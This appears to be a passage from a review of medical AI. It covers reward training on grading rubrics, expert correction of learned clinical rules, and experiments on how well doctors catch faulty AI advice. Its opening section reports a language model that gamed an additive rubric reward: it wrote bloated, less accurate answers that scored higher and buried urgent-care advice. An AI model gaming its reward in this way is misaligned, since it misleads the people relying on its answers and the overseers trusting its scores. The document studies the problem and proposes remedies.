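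On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The model's HealthBench score rose in the same training run, so a checklist written by physicians didn't reveal the decline either.

A possible reason is that about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded a reply for including something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, the corresponding shares are 76% and 22%. An expert can list what a good answer should mention, but an answer can be misleading or bloated in too many ways to list.

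An inaccurate grader makes this worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a cheaper grading model, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often the criterion had two requirements and the grader gave credit when only one was met. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to adding up the points. It also reports training a small model on machine-written medical criteria, then scoring it on two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which assess whether the reply makes the right decision for the person. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both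 consensus criteria for that case, one of which was that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

The researchers showed that the incentive existed before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower it.

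Their remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets all of them. Suppose making the right decision about urgency and reminding people to drink water are worth 1 point each, and the model does the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, independently. If the points simply add up, always including the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.5. If the two criteria form a group worth 2 points, always including the reminder raises it by only 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and any further increase has to come from making the right decision more often.

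Each group also has a failure clause that cancels all of the group's credit if the model makes an error such as delaying urgent care. This is closer to a prohibition than a deduction is, because nothing else in the group can make up for the error. But the model can still compensate by earning points in other groups.

ProRubric raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. Giving one overall rating based on the original criteria, as Gunjal and colleagues did, raised it to 36.7, while limiting the length of replies raised it to only 27.1. All of these scores were well below the untrained model's 54.1.

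Language models did the scoring in both studies, and neither study followed patients, so the evidence concerns the models' answers rather than patient care. The training criteria were machine-written, so using physicians' own criteria as the reward might cause a smaller decline. The same additive scoring improved a model trained on writing tasks, so the decline isn't universal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also includes a model trained without a reward, only to imitate the example answers supplied with the same medical data. It scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, higher than the untrained model and every model trained with a reward, and about the same as ProRubric on the conversation-specific criteria. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65% to 60%.

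## Having experts review and correct learned rules

Experts can also correct a program after it has learned, so they don't have to foresee every mistake. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. A less accurate program that learned if-then rules produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

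Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. After some thought, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and go to hospital sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This early treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

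The confounding here comes from treatment: asthma led to intensive care, and intensive care lowered the risk.

### Why the test data hid the fault

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 5%. The prediction looks excellent when researchers test it on other patients from the same hospital who also got intensive care, because about 5% of them die. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20%, the model's accuracy on the test gets worse.

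The same thing happened with real data. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of model that people can read. It had an AUC of 0.857 on patients held back for testing, the best of the five methods they compared, and it had learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana (2022) notes in slides that this error improves a model's score on the test set.

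The original team decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they had found the problem only because it appeared as a rule in a different program's output, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and looked safe as a result.

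Their caution seems justified, because the 2015 model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, probably for similar reasons. The old rule learner had found neither pattern. Reading one model's rules can reveal a fault in the data, but it doesn't show everything another model has learned from the same data.

### Correcting one term

The 2015 model was easy to correct because it adds up separate contributions:

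log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The function σ, also used in ProLoNets, turns the total into a probability. An expert can look at each curve and redraw it without changing the others.

Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which means a 10% risk of death, and the asthma term is −0.5. The total is then −2.7, and the predicted risk falls to 6%. Setting the asthma term to 0 brings it back to 10%, and redrawing it as +0.5 raises it to 15%. The data can't show whether +0.5 is the right size, since few patients with asthma went without prompt treatment, so the expert has to supply that number. Caruana and colleagues describe both repairs but don't report a test of the repaired model.

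Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. Other features, such as wheezing, can carry some of the same information, and the model may learn the same pattern from them, where it is harder to spot. Caruana recommends leaving the suspect feature in, letting the model learn the wrong effect, and then editing that effect.

Looking at the curves can also expose faults in the records. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and nobody in the data turned out to have a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever entered the data had apparently coded all normal rates as 0.

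This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, and they suggest sorting such a model's terms by importance. Sorting helps, but a harmful term can rank too low for anyone to notice, as tumour stage did in the bladder cancer study.

### Expert-augmented machine learning

In 2020, Gennatas and colleagues published a more systematic way to review rules, called expert-augmented machine learning, which directs attention to the rules where experts' judgments differ most from the data.

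The program starts with boosted trees like those of XGBoost and turns them into rules such as "under 10 years old and taking fewer than 30 breaths a minute", each of which is true or false for any patient. A regression method called LASSO then picks the rules to keep by setting the weights of unhelpful ones to exactly 0.

For each remaining rule, a survey shows experts the typical values for the patients who fit it, next to those for all patients. The experts say whether the subgroup has a higher or lower chance of a good outcome, on a five-point scale. The program averages their answers and ranks the rules from the lowest chance to the highest. It also ranks them by how often the good outcome actually occurred in the training data. The disagreement over rule k is

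dₖ = (model rank − expert rank) / SDₖ

where SDₖ is the standard deviation of the experts' answers. Dividing by it gives more weight to the experts when they agree with each other.

The program can use dₖ in two ways. In the soft version, it fits the rules' weights βₖ again by minimising

prediction error + λ Σ |dₖ| βₖ²

so a disputed rule needs stronger support from the data to keep a large weight. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the hard version, the program deletes the most disputed rules and refits the rest.

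### Children on ventilators

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children breathing through a tube in intensive care. Taking the tube out too early means putting it back, while leaving it in too long risks lung injury and pneumonia. The study covered 1,092 patients at two hospitals. Every four hours, the model predicted whether the child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later.

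The program selected 46 rules, and 25 clinicians (19 doctors, four nurses and two respiratory therapists) judged them. The survey typically took about 20 minutes, far less time than the MYCIN team's interviews.

The most disputed rule described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had not recently been listed as ineligible for a breathing test. In the training data, no case that fit this rule ended in success, so the model ranked it 1st, meaning the lowest chance of success. The clinicians ranked it 43rd. Their answers had a standard deviation of 0.65, so the disagreement was (1 − 43)/0.65, or about −65. No other rule had a disagreement larger than 38, positive or negative.

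It is unclear whether the clinicians or the model was right. Digitale and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have taken "12 hours" to mean that the child was ready unusually early, when it meant only that 12 hours had passed. The disagreement may also have arisen because the study left out children who were on the ventilator for less than 24 hours, who were probably the quick recoveries the clinicians had in mind. But the model's estimate of zero was too low. Among later patients at the first hospital, 20% of the cases that fit the rule ended in success, and at the second hospital 40% did.

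The researchers compared the original model with seven versions that used the clinicians' answers. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Version | Later patients, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No expert input | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule removed | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules removed | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules removed | 0.810 | 0.797 |
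| 10 rules removed | 0.808 | 0.795 |
| 11 rules removed | 0.808 | 0.796 |

In the main result, removing three rules lowered performance by 0.003 at the first hospital and raised it by 0.007 at the second. The gain at the second hospital means about seven more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000, which Digitale and colleagues say is unlikely to matter clinically.

Even that figure is probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers had no separate data for choosing among the versions and picked the best one by its results on the test sets. They acknowledge this and report all seven. Every version did better than the original model at the second hospital, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the choice. Most of the gain came from deleting the most disputed rule.

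The small loss at the first hospital and the gain elsewhere are consistent with the experts having removed patterns peculiar to that hospital's data. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* (Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the 2020 study, in which the experts' input improved predictions on a separate sample but not on the original test set. The experts in the 2020 study also found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder. Those in the ventilator study found no such major fault, and its two hospitals belong to the same health system, so it wasn't a severe test of whether the corrections carry over.

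The survey and the data also measured different things. The clinicians judged the chance of successfully removing the tube, but every case in which nobody tried counted as a failure in the data. Digitale and colleagues concede that the model mostly predicts when clinicians decide to remove the tube. This difference may explain some of the disagreement.

### An early-warning system for intensive care

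In a larger study, *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let experts rewrite rules as well as remove them. They used second-by-second readings of heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen from 1,702 patients at a Chinese hospital. They aimed to warn staff up to three hours before a patient's blood pressure or oxygen became dangerously low.

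A random forest yielded 3,198 rules, which LASSO cut to 389. Three experts then scored each rule from 1 (implausible) to 3 (consistent with clinical practice), and 180 rules remained. For each of these, a panel of 15 experts reviewed the cases in which the rule had raised an alarm, including the three hours of readings before the alarm, and could change the rule's conditions or add new ones. They settled disagreements by majority. Finally, a program searched for the best thresholds for the rewritten rules.

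Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous events the system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On test patients from the same hospital, the score was 0.48 for the full set of extracted rules, 0.52 for the 389 rules and 0.56 for the final 180. On 4,177 patients from an American hospital, the final system scored 0.53. The random forest scored 0.46 with its standard alarm threshold and 0.48 with a threshold chosen to maximise F1.

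The higher score came mainly from fewer false alarms. The expert-edited system caught 1,045 of the 2,529 events at the American hospital, while the forest with the tuned threshold caught 1,109. But more than 70% of the edited system's alarms were correct, compared with roughly half of the forest's, judging from its F1 score. The edited system also gave a median of only 20 minutes' notice, against 40 for the forest. It might therefore suit a ward overwhelmed by alarms better than one that needs time to prepare.

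Unlike the repaired pneumonia model, these edited rules went through a new test, at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The test doesn't show how much the experts contributed, because the main results include no score for the unreviewed 389 rules at the American hospital, and the thresholds changed at the same time as the rules. Running the same threshold search on the 389 rules would have separated the two effects.

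### Correcting rules is easier than writing them

Trojan and colleagues compared rules that an expert wrote unaided with rules that a program learned, both meant to predict unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital. Their data came from 214 cancer patients who recorded symptoms in a phone app. The expert's rules, which used conditions such as "fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough", predicted none of the 54 visits in the data.

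In a test on about 2,500 daily entries, the learned rules caught only 6 of the 32 entries that should have raised an alarm and produced 122 false alarms. But when two oncologists reviewed a set of seven learned rules, they understood them easily, found six reasonable and suggested improvements to several. For one rule, which combined low wellbeing with a term from the patient's diagnosis, they suggested also requiring nausea, fatigue or pain. For others, they proposed a blood test for infection before anyone called the patient in.

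The researchers re-tested only one of these edits, which added a condition to a rule. A larger share of the rule's alarms were then correct, but it caught fewer of the visits. An extra condition can only remove alarms, so it could not have helped the rule catch more visits. The researchers don't report how many visits the edited rule missed, so we can't tell whether the change was worthwhile.

The MYCIN team had also found that experts criticise rules more easily with a case in front of them, and later programs used this finding. In 1996, Webb's *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts* described a system that let experts edit learned rules without a knowledge engineer. The system could show them which cases a rule got right and wrong. An expert could also mark a rule as final, so that later learning would not change it, or as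 a draft for the program to improve.

### Policies written as rules

All the rules so far make predictions. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes a program that learns rules for choosing actions, so experts can read the policy itself. Each rule has the form "if all these conditions hold, take this action". A condition compares a feature with a fixed number or with another feature. It can also multiply a feature by a coefficient, raise it to a power, or use its value from an earlier time. A default action applies when no rule fits.

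In this grammar, a policy for the fluids example might be:

- If pressure < 65, and pressure < 0.9 × pressure two hours ago, and heart failure = 0, give 500 ml.
- Otherwise, give nothing.

The program starts with random rule sets and evolves them much as RHEA evolves neural networks, except that crossover mixes the parents' rules and mutation changes things like thresholds and conditions. It also counts how often each rule applies so it can remove unused ones.

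Shahrzad and colleagues compared these rule sets with evolved neural networks on a heart-failure task. The policy chose one of two interventions for each patient, and a surrogate model predicted the patient's chance of death. Over ten runs, the predicted death rate averaged 10.8% with the best rule sets and 10.7% with the best networks, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.76). On a diabetes task with two goals, the networks did slightly but significantly better.

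Readable rules therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly on these tasks, at least as measured by the surrogates. Nobody treated a patient with either kind of policy. The heart-failure surrogate was also weak, with a correlation of 0.33 between its predictions and the real outcomes (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its two "interventions" were ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Doctors can try to improve these measurements but can't prescribe them.

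The rules were also harder to read than one would expect from the grammar. One heart-failure policy had 47 rules, and 29 remained after the researchers removed those that never applied. Many compared unrelated quantities, such as a multiple of the patient's smoking status with a multiple of their diabetes status. A doctor can follow the arithmetic of such a rule without knowing whether the rule makes sense.

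For the diabetes task, an expert translated one seven-rule policy into plain English. The sixth rule prescribed insulin to patients aged 30 to 60 who had a musculoskeletal diagnosis and came in as emergencies, unless they were Asian or a court had sent them. This dependence on race would have been hard to find in a neural network. Shahrzad and colleagues say that race is a medically valid consideration here, though they give no evidence for this. They add that experts could remove such a condition where it isn't valid.

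The paper lists a tool for editing rules as future work and reports no test of an edited policy. The details of an edit matter. Removing the condition about race from the insulin rule would extend insulin to more patients, while deleting the whole rule would take insulin away from everyone the rule covered. Patients covered by no other rule would then get the default drug, glipizide.

The expert also accepted the seven rules as a meaningful treatment policy. This is hard to understand, because one rule prescribes tolazamide, a tablet for type 2 diabetes in adults, whenever the admission type is "newborn". Making a rule readable gives reviewers the chance to object, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

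### Deleting something true

A learned rule may surprise experts because their own beliefs are wrong. Webb pointed out that experts learn through training and habit to attend to certain factors, while a program may consider solutions they overlook. If reviewers delete every rule that contradicts their beliefs, they may discard the most useful rules the program found.

Two of the most disputed rules in the ventilator study may be examples of this. They described children who had been on a ventilator for weeks. The clinicians ranked the two groups' chances 8th and 17th from the bottom, but the groups ranked 26th and 32nd in the data. Digitale and colleagues think the clinicians may have given too much weight to time on the ventilator, since most children eventually come off it successfully.

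Dividing by the standard deviation can make such mistakes worse. For one rule, the two rankings were only 9 places apart, but the clinicians' answers were so similar (a standard deviation of 0.29) that the disagreement score was 31. For another, the rankings were 22 places apart but the score was only 21, because the clinicians disagreed among themselves. Giving more weight to agreement makes sense if agreement is a sign of knowledge, but people who trained in the same way can share a mistake, and the formula then penalises a true rule more heavily.

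The soft penalty offers some protection, because a disputed rule with strong support in the data can keep part of its weight. In the ventilator study, this version did slightly worse at the second hospital than removing three rules (0.796 against 0.799), which is a small loss if experts are often wrong. Wang and colleagues used a different safeguard, stating that they removed a rule only if it had the lowest expert score and was in the least accurate third. That condition could remove at most 130 of the 389 rules, but they removed 209. They also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may explain some of the rest.

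A serious weakness of these safeguards is that they would also have protected the asthma rule. Because the rule was accurate on the hospital's records, it would have ranked above the least accurate third, and the data supporting it would have outweighed a soft penalty. Accuracy on past records doesn't show whether a pattern is a true discovery or depends on how doctors treated the patients.

It is more useful to ask reviewers whether a rule would still hold if the hospital acted on it. Caruana notes that the asthma rule is good for an insurer predicting deaths under existing care but bad for deciding whom to admit. Reviewers can remove it from an admission policy without denying that the pattern exists. The pattern also suggests that prompt, intensive treatment saves lives, which someone should follow up.

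Caruana and colleagues suspected that early treatment explained the patterns for both chest pain and lung disease, but proposed to investigate before removing them. Investigators could check whether these patients reached intensive care sooner, and how similar patients fared when they didn't. If investigators can't tell from the records, the doctors' explanation remains a plausible guess, and it may take a trial to find out whether the rule is safe to follow.

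## How reliably reviewers catch a bad recommendation

The clinicians who checked the ventilator rules reviewed a whole model before anyone relied on it. They could take their time, and the researchers could compare their answers with the data. A doctor reviewing a recommendation on a ward, by contrast, sees one patient and one suggested dose, has a few minutes to decide, and usually can't tell whether the model is reliable for patients like this one. Yet people usually mean this bedside check when they say a system is safe because a doctor makes the final decision.

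### What has to go right

Suppose a policy recommends 500 ml of fluid for a patient with heart failure. A doctor's review can protect this patient only if four conditions are met. The doctor must look at the information that shows the fault, here the note about heart failure. The doctor must recognise the dose as a mistake rather than a clever discovery by the software. The doctor must have the time and authority to change it. The doctor's correction must be an improvement, and the same doctor must not spoil recommendations that were fine.

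If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the review protects 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the patients who get a bad recommendation. About a third of bad recommendations still do harm, even though no single step looks weak.

The best-known threat to the argument is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own judgment or the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, such as giving the 500 ml because the software recommended it, from errors of omission, such as missing fluid in the lungs because no alert appeared. Experiments that deliberately give wrong advice measure only errors of commission.

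### Looking in the right place

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who saw the formula gave estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

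People who saw a formula with only two features predicted the model's output best, but this didn't help them correct it, so following a model's reasoning and finding fault with it are apparently different skills.

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people policies for the cart-pole task in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network, and asked what each policy would do in five situations. People worked faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them as easier to use. The participants did not have to find mistakes, so the study is limited evidence of how reliably reviewers catch a bad recommendation.

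The readable trees also differed from the trained policies they came from. To produce them, the researchers replaced each policy's gradual tests with sharp yes-or-no tests on single features. On lunar lander, this cut the best tree's average reward from 97.9 to −88. An expert who approves one version of such a policy has therefore learned little about the other.

Doctors' eye movements give more direct evidence of what reviewers look at. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive-care doctors treat simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a screen showing doses recommended by an AI. Eye tracking worked for 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so they had noticed something, but they didn't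 look more at the AI's explanation or go back to the monitor and chart. They had already examined the patient, so perhaps they didn't need to check those again, but the explanation doesn't seem to have helped them work out what was wrong.

### Telling a fault from a good idea

A reviewer can see a fault without recognising it. Vallon and colleagues tested whether clinicians could tell their constrained model of prostate cancer survival from the unconstrained one. Six clinicians judged 36 patients each, for a total of 216 cases. For each patient, they saw a bar chart for each model showing the SHAP values of its five most important features, and chose the AI prediction they thought was better. The researchers didn't tell them how the models differed.

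The clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations were further apart, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in their SHAP values. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34 (log-odds coefficient 0.29, p = 0.031), which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could help to train such models, but it doesn't show that clinicians can reliably identify the better model. Overall, they chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2%), which is no better than chance, and their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5. The test was also easier than normal use in one respect, because the researchers had picked pairs of models with unusually different explanations. A doctor on a ward would see only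 one explanation, with nothing to compare it with.

The charts may have been the wrong tool. A chart for one patient shows how much the cancer's stage contributed to the prediction, but not how the prediction would change if the stage were worse, which is what the unconstrained model gets wrong. A plot of predicted survival against stage makes this error easy to see.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a much larger test with deliberately wrong advice. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician judged two cases unaided, three with a standard model and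 three with a model the researchers had systematically biased.

| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The harm from bad advice was about four times the benefit of good advice. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of good and bad predictions, a model without explanations would do more harm than good once more than about 20% of its predictions were as bad as the biased model's.

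A bad dose recommendation is harder to recognise than a wrong diagnosis, because nobody knows the best dose of fluid for a given patient with sepsis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, a dose from the AI Clinician (a policy learned from hospital records), or that dose with a list of the features behind it. The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the advice any more or less closely than the others.

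The study shows that advice changes prescriptions, but it cannot show whether doctors catch bad advice, because there was no correct dose. It does cast doubt on surveys in which doctors say that explanations help them.

### Wrong advice from language models

The most relevant recent evidence comes from studies of chatbots, because doctors already use them and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

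These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received error-free advice. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. That average includes the three cases in which both groups received sound advice, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

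The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course didn't fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

People wrote the errors in that trial, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used mistakes that GPT-4 made itself. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw either a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps doctors identify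 and correct the model's errors.

One study of radiologists using GPT-4 gives only weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps them judge its diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25 to 31% with a plain diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't make them better at rejecting mistakes. Some of the step-by-step format's overall advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with that format and 75% with a plain diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the difference wasn't significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong.

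The list of five misled radiologists the most. When its first item was wrong, they adopted it in 63 to 80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early. Some of them would have made the same mistake without the advice, so these figures overstate its influence, but the difference between the formats is still too large to ignore.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' suggestions helped less-experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased answers removed much of that benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

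Experience helps reviewers resist some kinds of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Some evidence from a working clinic points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. A program trained to tell the notes apart did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

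The planted-error experiments showed reviewers bad recommendations much more often than a good system would. In the tests with hospital clinicians, intensive-care doctors and doctors in Pakistan, between a third and a half of the AI's recommendations were bad. A reviewer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row may well be less alert to the next one, so these experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

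### Time and authority

Festor and colleagues' simulation produced the most encouraging results. Each doctor saw four patients with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure rises to 92% when it includes cases in which a doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors neither objected nor asked for help with about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

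But the conditions were favourable. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge could make doctors look better at stopping them than they are. The doctors had no other patients waiting and nobody hurried them. They also knew that no one had yet tested the system prospectively, which gave them good reason to be suspicious of it. On a ward, they might have to judge a dose that was only moderately wrong, and do so between two emergencies.

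Time matters most when advice is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its advice gets harder to check independently. A doctor can take seconds to check a dose against a note about heart failure, but checking whether a model has misestimated the effect of vasopressors on patients like the one being treated could require a research project.

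A recommendation's authority depends partly on what colleagues say about it. In the simulation, a researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade each doctor to accept an unsafe recommendation. This worked on only two of the 38 doctors, both of them junior. A real senior consultant or a hospital policy would presumably be harder to resist.

### Corrections that make things worse

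The same doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose they reviewed 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 were unsafe. At these rates they would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and 276 of the safe ones, so about seven out of eight interventions would block a safe recommendation. This may do no harm, because the doctor's own dose may be just as good. But if the policy is better than the doctors, each of these interventions gives up some of its advantage.

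People do override good advice. The apartment-price experiments found that on ordinary apartments people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may not have known how to question it, but their answers left out most of what it could have contributed.

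Medical Economics also reports, more generally, that where AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work lowered performance. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

These comparisons measure average accuracy, but a hospital may also want a reviewer to prevent rare disasters. It could reasonably accept slightly worse results on ordinary patients in return, but only if the reviewer does catch those disasters, and automation bias makes this uncertain.

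Reviewers' skills may also fade. *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* (Harvey, 2025) describes a study in which experienced doctors who had used AI to look for signs of colon cancer found fewer of them when it was switched off. Doctors whom a hospital relies on to catch the software's mistakes could gradually become less able to do so.

### What helps reviewers

People seem to catch more of a machine's mistakes when they give their own answer before seeing the machine's, and asking them to do so takes little effort. In the third apartment experiment, people priced every apartment before they met the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Because these were separate experiments, other differences could have contributed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that clinicians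 deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation also had to state a dose before they saw the recommendation, which may be one reason they caught so many unsafe ones.

Another remedy is to point out unusual cases. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a note saying that an apartment's layout was peculiar. Among people who got the note, those who saw the formula corrected the bad price about as well as those who didn't see it. This supports the idea that the formula had distracted people from the three bathrooms. For a treatment policy, software could use a measure like the guard in the sepsis study to warn the doctor about unfamiliar cases as well as to restrict the policy.

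A system can also refer only some cases to people, which leaves them more time for each. In Festor and colleagues' study, the doctors themselves chose which cases to refer, and they asked for a second opinion more often after an unsafe recommendation (57% of cases) than after a safe one (36%). However, no senior doctor reviewed these cases, so the 92% figure assumes that a senior would have rejected every unsafe dose.

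Software can make the referrals instead, by sending a doctor the cases in which the policy is least certain. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe. If the software refers 200, including 35 of the unsafe ones, a doctor who stops 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe recommendations would stop 29 unsafe ones and 48 safe ones. Full review would stop 276 safe ones, but it would let only 8 unsafe recommendations through, compared with 21 under referral. Referral would catch more unsafe recommendations only if the burden of checking all 1,000 lowered the share of them the doctor stops below 58%. This could happen, since the radiologists with wrong mammogram suggestions did worse than that.

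How well referral by uncertainty works depends on whether the policy's uncertainty is high when its recommendation is wrong. A model's predictions may be uncertain for a patient unlike any in its records. But the pneumonia model's records included many patients with asthma, nearly all of whom had survived, so it could have recommended sending such patients home with high confidence and been wrong. Referral by uncertainty would then have kept them away from doctors who knew not to send them home. A hospital would need a separate rule that sends every patient with asthma to a doctor, and somebody with medical knowledge would have to think of it.

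## Testing a policy before and during use

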